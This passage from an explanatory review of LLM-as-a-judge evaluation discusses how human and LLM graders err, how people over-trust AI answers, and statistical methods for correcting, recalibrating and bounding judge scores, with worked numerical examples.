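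Fatigue can make human graders more likely to misread in a long session. An LLM judge that grades each answer in a new conversation doesn't have this problem. Szymanski and colleagues shuffled the questions for each expert, which stops tiredness from always affecting the same answers, but only breaks or shorter sessions can reduce the tiredness.

Graders without specialist knowledge may also prefer different answers than experts do. Szymanski and colleagues asked ten members of the public for each field to make the same comparisons as the dietitians and psychologists.

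| Agreement on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with each other | 75% | 72% |
| Experts with GPT-4 | 64% | 60% |
| Members of the public with GPT-4 | 80% | 80% |

Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert raised its agreement with the experts by 4 points and lowered its agreement with the public by 4. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 was closer to the public because developers train such models mainly on the preferences of non-experts. A company that compared GPT-4's judgements only with the public's would overestimate how well it could replace a dietitian as a judge. Each group judged only 25 questions per field, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

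### Confirmation bias in people who check AI answers

People who know an AI system's answer may look for evidence that supports it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, asked 106 freelancers 48 two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. For each question, participants:

1. stated how likely each option was to be correct;
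2. read an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and revised their probabilities;
3. researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave their final probabilities.

Participants' confidence in GPT-4's answer rose after they read it and again after the research, even when the answer was wrong. The rise was smaller for wrong answers, so the research helped people somewhat to tell right answers from wrong ones. But someone who weighed the evidence correctly would, on average, have become less confident in the wrong answers. When they found nothing against an answer, many participants took that as a sign that it was right. One wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

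GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, while the participants' final accuracy was 73% to 74%. Accepting its answer every time would have been slightly more accurate than checking it for 20 minutes. Half of the participants got a list of research questions from GPT-4 to help them check its answer, but the list had no overall benefit. When GPT-4's answer was wrong, experts thought only 39% of the suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth.

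Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an influential 2022 experiment in which people working with a model did better than either alone. On factual questions, people were more often right when they exchanged fewer messages with the model. They may have answered what they knew and trusted the model on the rest. That strategy raises accuracy, but it leaves the model's answers unchecked on questions where the model knows more than the person. The bias may be weaker in experts, who have more knowledge to test a wrong answer against.

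### Agreement without accuracy

Suppose two graders are each right on 80% of pass-or-fail verdicts. They agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, this happens 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. If they make exactly the same errors, they always agree, but each is still right only 80% of the time.

The same calculation applies to the experts in TASTE. If each pair of proposals has a right answer and the experts' errors are independent, 77% agreement means each expert is right about 87% of the time. If the experts share assumptions that may be wrong, we can't infer their accuracy from how often they agree.

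We can't tell from the grades alone whether the LLM judges or the trained people were wrong about Sunkavalli's English essays. All 11 judges gave lower average grades than the people on all four sets. Averaging the judges' grades would still leave a gap of about 19% of the scale, because averaging can't remove an error that all of them share. But the two people agreed so closely partly because they had trained on the same standards, which could be too lenient.

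Agreement between different kinds of evidence can mislead too, if both come from LLMs. Contreras had the 25 models describe their own behaviour in a questionnaire. Their descriptions of how helpfully they adapted to users correlated at 0.53 with the LLM judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. A researcher without human ratings might have taken the 0.53 as confirmation that the descriptions were accurate. The difference between the two correlations is only just statistically significant, so the comparison needs repeating with more models.

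Evaluators can test accuracy more directly by including some answers whose quality they can establish independently, such as correct answers to which they have added an error. A panel that passes these altered answers is wrong, even if its members all agree.

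## Can scores be corrected after they are collected?

An evaluator can measure how often a judge is wrong by having it grade answers of known quality, then use those error rates to correct scores the judge has already given. Most corrections need a large set of answers that only the judge has graded and a smaller calibration set that people have graded too.

### Correcting a pass rate

A judge's pass rate, which includes bad answers passed by mistake, is on average (1 − specificity) + true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1). Subtracting the first term from both sides and then dividing gives the correction:

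$$\text{true rate}=\frac{\text{observed rate}+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}$$

If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70 passes 50% of a system's answers, the corrected rate is 0.20 / 0.65, or about 31%. Of 1,000 answers, about 308 are good, and the judge passes 292 of them. It also passes 208 of the 692 bad ones, for a total of 500.

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. Lee and colleagues apply it to LLM judges and add a confidence interval. The interval has to allow for two samples, because the observed rate comes from a limited number of answers, and the sensitivity and specificity come from a limited number of human labels. Apart from some small-sample adjustments, the variance of the corrected rate is

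$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n}+(1-t)^2\,\dfrac{b(1-b)}{m_b}+t^2\,\dfrac{a(1-a)}{m_a}}{(a+b-1)^2}$$

where *p* is the observed rate, *t* the corrected rate, *a* the sensitivity and *b* the specificity. The judge graded *n* answers, and the calibration set contains $m_a$ good answers and $m_b$ bad ones.

If the judge in the example grades 1,000 answers and the calibration set has 100 good and 100 bad ones, the corrected score is 31%, with a 95% interval of plus or minus 11 points. The uncorrected score has a narrower interval, 50% plus or minus 3 points, but it is centred on the wrong number. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, intervals around the uncorrected score almost never contained the true rate, while the corrected intervals did about 95% of the time.

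Over three quarters of the variance in the example comes from the specificity, because most of the answers are bad and the judge is less reliable on bad answers. Even if the judge graded an unlimited number of answers, the margin would only fall to 10 points. Lee and colleagues recommend running a small pilot to find which error rate matters more, then collecting more of the labels used to estimate it. Their rule would change the calibration set to about 142 bad answers and 58 good ones, which would also reduce the margin to about 10 points without any extra labels.

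The correction becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, because the judge then passes good and bad answers at nearly the same rate. With a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.5, the denominator is 0.1, so an error of one percentage point in the observed rate moves the corrected rate by ten points. The formula can also give impossible results: if the judge in the first example had passed only 25% of the answers, the corrected rate would be −8%. This can happen by chance or because the judge makes fewer false passes on the new answers than on the calibration set.

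### When human labels alone are better

An evaluator with 200 human labels might do better without the judge. If people graded a random sample of 200 of the system's answers and found 31% of them good, the margin of error would be 6 points, which is narrower than the margin for the judge's corrected score.

Lee and colleagues calculated that a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad answers is worth using only if it is right on at least 85% of each. This holds even if it can grade an unlimited number of answers and the true rate is 50%, where a judge helps most. None of the seven judges they tested on human preferences from Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, though stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, even GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

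Another advantage of the correction, which this comparison leaves out, is that an evaluator can reuse one calibration set for many systems, whereas grading without a judge requires new human labels for each. Reusing the set is safe only if the judge makes the same kinds of error on every system.

### When the judge's errors change

Unlike the formula, a simpler correction requires the calibration set to have the same share of good answers as the test set. It subtracts the judge's average error on the calibration set from the new score, as in the basic form of prediction-powered inference. If half of the calibration answers were good, the judge in the example would pass 62.5% of them, 12.5 points too many. Subtracting 12.5 points from the observed 50% gives 37.5%, although the true rate is 31%. The simpler correction can have a lower variance, so it may be the better choice when the two sets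 are alike.

Neither correction works if the judge treats one system's answers differently from another's. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) gives an example in which a new version of a system raises the true pass rate by 2 points to 65%, but the judge's rate of passing good answers is 3 points lower for the new version. The judge's ordinary errors shrink the measured gain to 1.7 points, and the extra good answers it fails subtract 1.95 points, so the new version appears to be 0.25 points worse. More test questions would only make this wrong result look more certain. A judge that favours its own model family or longer answers could easily cause a difference of this size, so an evaluator comparing two systems with similar pass rates needs human labels for both.

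The labels themselves can also be misleading. Guerdan and colleagues found that forced choices make some judges look better than they are, and the same problem affects error rates estimated from those choices. People may also have graded an unrepresentative sample, such as only the answers that users complained about. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) combines labels from such a sample with ratings from LLMs playing human personas and a model of how the sample differs from the full set of answers.

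### Bias created by the ends of the scale

On a longer scale, an evaluator might subtract the judge's average error from every grade. This goes wrong at the ends of the scale, where errors can go in only one direction. Suppose a judge gives the right grade half the time, a grade one point too high a quarter of the time, and a grade one point too low a quarter of the time. If it cannot go above 5 or below 1, its average grades are as follows.

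| True grade | Judge's average grade | Apparent bias |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.75 | Severe by 0.25 |
| 3 | 3.00 | None |
| 1 | 1.25 | Lenient by 0.25 |

Noise in the judge's scores makes it seem harsh towards excellent answers and lenient towards terrible ones, even though it favours neither. Noise also makes the judge seem to avoid the ends of the scale. An evaluator could therefore mistake noise for a bias against a strong system. The effect is most extreme in pass/fail grading, where every error on a good answer lowers its grade and every error on a bad answer raises it.

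A judge that avoids the bottom of the scale can reverse the sign of a measured effect. *CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark of how far chatbots encourage one-sided emotional attachment, used two LLM judges. It measures effects by subtracting each chatbot's score in control conversations from its score in the conversations of interest. One judge gave the controls an average of 0.29, but the other rarely gave a 0 and averaged 1.21. The second judge's higher control scores made the measured effects smaller, and negative for both Claude models. The judges still ranked the chatbots almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.98, so the researchers trust the ranking but treat the sizes of the effects as specific to the first judge.

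Researchers can test whether a limit of the scale explains a result by looking at grades far from that limit. Kapetanovic and colleagues found that judges lowered their grades after seeing an earlier failing score. They considered whether this happened only because many texts already had high grades and had little room to rise. Scores did fall further near the top of the scale. But of 60 judge-text combinations that were not near the top, 50 still had lower scores, with an average fall of 0.23 points, so the limit could not fully explain the result.

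Another approach is to treat a 5 as "5 or more". *The As-If Machine* (2026), a study of people's attitudes to policy risks, did this with a Tobit model, which estimates how far opinions would have spread if the scale had continued. In one experiment, the share of people choosing the top option rose by 7 to 11 percentage points after the treatment, and the Tobit model estimated larger effects than an ordinary regression. The method usually assumes the hidden opinions follow a bell curve, which nobody can check beyond the end of the scale.

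The ends of the scale can also make a correction look better than it is. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) shifted each judge's grades by the whole number of levels that best matched the human labels, and set any grade that went past an end of the scale to the level at that end. Suppose 80% of the human labels on a three-level scale are 3s, and a judge picks 2 or 3 at random. Moving its grades up one level turns them all into 3s, so they match 80% of the labels even though the original grades were random.

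### Estimating judge and system together

Researchers at UK AISI propose a regression that avoids subtracting points from grades. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, assume that each grade comes from a position φ on a hidden continuous scale with no ends. Cutpoints divide the hidden scale into grades, so a position between the third and fourth cutpoints would most naturally get a 4. For an evaluation with two graders and two systems, the model is

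$$\ln\frac{P(\text{grade}\le j)}{P(\text{grade}>j)}=c_j-\varphi,\qquad \varphi=\beta_0+\beta_1\,\text{grader}+\beta_2\,\text{system}$$

Here $c_j$ is the cutpoint between grades *j* and *j* + 1. The grader term is +1 for the LLM judge and −1 for the person, so the judge's bias on the hidden scale is 2β₁. Software estimates the cutpoints along with the other parameters, so the steps from 3 to 4 and from 4 to 5 can differ in size.

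A constant bias on the hidden scale can therefore affect some grades more than others. Suppose the cutpoint between 3 and 4 is at 0.5, the one between 4 and 5 is at 3, and a person places an answer at 1. The person has a 62% chance of giving at least a 4 and a 12% chance of giving a 5. For a judge that is one unit harsher, the chances are 38% and 5%, which are 24 and 7 percentage points lower.

Dubois and colleagues illustrate the method with an imaginary researcher, Florence, who grades 100 answers from two systems, A and B, on a scale of 1 to 10 and has an LLM judge grade them too. The regression shows that the judge grades lower than Florence and that A is better than B, and it gives a range of plausible values for each difference. If the whole range for the judge's bias falls between about −0.18 and 0.18 on the hidden scale, Florence can treat the judge as equivalent to herself for practical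 purposes.

In this example, the judge's severity would not have changed the ranking, because both graders graded both systems. The regression matters more when the grading is uneven. If Florence had graded most of A's answers and the judge most of B's, a plain average would have given A an unfair advantage. Evaluators can also add terms to the regression for an answer's length or a judge's preference for a particular system. *Quantifying Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, a later version of the work, adds simulations of how well graders would agree without their systematic biases. If they would still agree poorly, correcting the biases will not make the judge reliable on individual answers.

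The regression resembles the Rasch model that Sunkavalli used for essay graders, and both assume that a bias stays constant unless the analyst adds a term to let it vary. Florence's data are simulated, so the example shows how the method works but not how well it fits real judges. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) tested a related model on real data from six LLM judges and found that a few human-labelled answers could bring the judges' scores closer to people's.

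### What averaging several judges removes

Evaluators without human labels often average several judges instead, and a panel of three did reduce bias in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's experiment. To see the limits of this, suppose every judge's grades are 0.5 points too high, and each judge also makes independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. The typical error of an average over *k* judges is then

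$$\sqrt{0.5^2+\frac{0.6^2}{k}}$$

This is 0.78 points for one judge and 0.58 for four. Adding more judges can't bring it below 0.5, because averaging cancels only the errors that differ between judges. Contreras makes the same criticism of common precautions such as combining judges and reporting how well they agree.

The model in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* separates the error that judges share from each judge's own error when an evaluator changes something about the prompt. One term measures how far the change moves all the judges' scores, and another measures how much further it moves each judge's. The model can detect a shared sensitivity to the change, but not a bias that the judges share under every condition, because without human labels such a bias can't be distinguished from a real difference in quality.

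Scores also depend on which models do the judging. In *Who Judges Matters*, judges from all four model families favoured answers from their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Changing the panel's make-up altered 18.5% of outcomes compared with a panel that represented the families equally. Three judges from one family may therefore be worse than three from different families, even if they are individually more accurate.

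### Recalibrating a stated confidence

Recalibration corrects confidence instead of grades. If a judge is right on 75% of the verdicts to which it gives 95% confidence, the evaluator replaces 95% with 75%. With too few labels to do this for every level of confidence, evaluators usually fit a simple curve. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of every probability by one number, *T*:

$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}}=\frac{1}{T}\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

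When *T* is 2, 95% confidence becomes 81% and 80% becomes 67%. Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by one number and adds another, so it can also move every probability up or down.

Neither method changes the order of the verdicts (as long as Platt's multiplier is positive), so neither helps identify which are wrong. Corrections to grades have the same limit. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) distinguishes between an update that makes a judge uniformly harsher and one that changes how much weight it gives to different criteria. Recalibration can reverse the first, but the second changes how some answers rank against each other, and a recalibration that preserves order can't restore the original ranking.

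### Does a recalibration carry over to another task?

Recalibration would be more useful if it worked on tasks without labels. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, from September 2026, tested this on eight tasks, including mathematics, coding and summarisation, by fitting a curve on one task and applying it to each of the others. In the main experiment, eight judges with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters graded answers from a small Qwen model. Before recalibration, the judges' average Brier score was 0.414, far worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always stating 50%.

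| Curve | Change in Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|
| Platt, fitted on another task | −0.052 | 34% |
| Temperature, fitted on another task | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature, fitted on all the other tasks | −0.163 | 17% |
| Platt, fitted on 16 labels from the new task | −0.136 | 12% |
| Temperature, fitted on 16 labels from the new task | −0.171 | 9% |

Recalibrating with sixteen labels from the new task was the safest option, but the best result was still an average Brier score of 0.243, barely better than the 0.25 from stating 50% every time. Recalibration mostly made these judges less overconfident. Platt scaling probably transferred badly because its extra parameter reflects how often answers were right on the old task, and that rate may be quite different on the new one.

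Reusing a correction from another task was riskier for better judges. With four judges of 7 to 9 billion parameters, a Platt curve from another task worsened the Brier score in 55% of transfers. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the only frontier judge, it worsened the average Brier score by 0.052, while using 16 labels from the new task improved it by the same amount and never made it worse. The Sonnet results are the most relevant to current evaluations, but they come from one model and only 40 answers per task.

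The difference in accuracy between two tasks did not reliably predict whether a correction would transfer badly from one to the other. Its correlation with the change in the Brier score was 0.25, with an interval that included zero, and fell to 0.09 when another model wrote the answers. This is because accuracy can stay the same while the meaning of a stated confidence changes. Suppose half the answers are right on each of two tasks, and the judge states 75% confidence for half of the answers and 25% for the rest. Those probabilities may be exactly right on one task and reversed on the other, where only 25% of the answers given 75% confidence are right.

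Recalibration can also disrupt decisions that depend on a fixed threshold. The researchers accepted an answer if the judge gave it a probability of at least 50%. After Platt scaling with data from other tasks, the share of accepted answers fell from 74% to 37%, and the average loss from the decisions rose from 0.507 to 0.728. An evaluator who recalibrates a judge should therefore set the threshold again.

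### Training a judge on the spread of opinion

If labels are plentiful, an evaluator can train the judge on them and grade the answers again. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li and colleagues trained small judges to predict how graders would split, and compared two ways of using about 50,000 labels. The first used 5,000 pairs with ten labels each and trained the judge to write the share of votes. The second used 50,000 pairs with one yes-or-no label each and rewarded the judge with one minus the squared error of its probability.

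The second method works because squared error is a proper scoring rule, which means the judge scores best on average when it gives the true share of votes, even though it is shown only individual votes.

| Measure | 5,000 pairs, ten labels each | 50,000 pairs, one label each |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error, Gemma-2-9B | 0.097 | 0.076 |
| Squared error, Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.114 | 0.089 |
| Agreement with majority, Gemma-2-9B | 83.1% | 87.1% |
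| Agreement with majority, Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.6% | 85.8% |

Many single labels beat fewer pooled ones, which Li and colleagues attribute to the greater variety of pairs. But one group was trained by imitating written examples and the other by reinforcement learning, so the experiment can't separate the effect of variety from that of the training method.

The labels in the table came from Gemini personas, and the advantage nearly disappeared on 1,000 pairs that three human experts had labelled. Judges trained on single labels agreed with the experts' majority on about 73% of pairs, and those trained on pooled labels agreed on about 72% if they had also learned to write out their reasoning. All of them did better than GPT-4, which agreed on 66%. This test used only the experts' majority choice, so it doesn't show whether the judges could predict how much people would disagree.

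Temperature scaling provided much of the benefit of training with far less computation. It cut the squared error of Gemma's token probabilities from 0.116 to 0.084, compared with 0.076 after training, and gave a slightly lower expected calibration error than any of the trained versions. Training did more to reduce the effect of answer order. Qwen chose the same winner in both orders 50% of the time when it simply stated a probability, and 90% after training on single labels.

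### Intervals for individual grades

A corrected average says little about any one answer. For that, an evaluator can give a prediction interval, a range of grades that should contain the human one. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* cites work by Sheng and colleagues (2025), who built such intervals for LLM judges with a method called conformal prediction. In its simplest form, it has three steps:

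1. People and the judge grade the same 99 answers.
2. The evaluator lists the 99 gaps between the two grades from smallest to largest, and takes the 90th.
3. If that gap is 1 point, the interval for each new answer is the judge's grade plus or minus 1.

The interval will contain the human grade for at least 90% of new answers, on average over repeated calibration samples. This holds however poor the judge is, because a worse judge gets wider intervals, but it requires the new answers to come from the same source as the 99. The guarantee applies to answers as a whole, not to each kind. For example, if a fifth of the answers are hard, intervals that cover 98% of easy answers and only 58% of hard ones still cover 90% overall.

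On a short scale, a valid interval may be too wide to be useful. If the judge gives the reply about the Moon a 3, with an interval from 2 to 4, and the passing score is 4, the interval doesn't show whether the reply passes, so another grader needs to score it.

### Passing doubtful cases on

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, let a judge grade only the pairs on which it is confident enough, and pass the rest to a stronger judge. Their cascade ran from Mistral 7B through GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 Turbo. To measure confidence, they had each judge imitate several annotators and checked how far the imitations agreed. They chose each judge's cut-off with about 500 human-labelled pairs:

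1. Software starts with a very strict cut-off and counts how often the judge disagrees with people on the pairs above it.
2. It calculates how high the true disagreement rate could plausibly be. If the judge disagreed on 10 of 100 pairs, for example, the rate could be about 15%.
3. It lowers the cut-off step by step, and stops before this upper limit exceeds what the evaluator will tolerate.

The table shows why the upper limit matters. The target was 85% agreement with human preferences on Chatbot Arena, and the researchers repeated the test with 1,000 random splits of the data.

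| Rule | Pairs graded | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 grades every pair | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4 grades when its confidence is at least 85% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4, with a cut-off that just met the target on the labelled pairs | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Cascade, with the upper limit | 63.2% | 91.0% |

Jung and colleagues set the method to succeed in at least 90% of runs, and it met that target. GPT-4 graded only 17.5% of the pairs that the cascade accepted.

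Like a prediction interval, the guarantee assumes that the labelled pairs resemble the new ones. It still held in one test where the two sets came from different chatbots, and the cascade graded only slightly fewer pairs. But changing chatbots is a smaller shift than changing tasks, where recalibration often failed. The guarantee covers only agreement with people, so the cascade can repeat their mistakes. The judges it used are also now old.

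The cascade left about 37% of the Arena pairs ungraded, which people would have to grade. If their preferences count as correct, agreement over the whole set would be about 91%. An evaluator who dropped these pairs instead would get a score for an easier set of pairs. When Jung and colleagues collected several human opinions per pair, an average of 90% of people chose the majority answer on the pairs the cascade graded, compared with 82% on those it left out.
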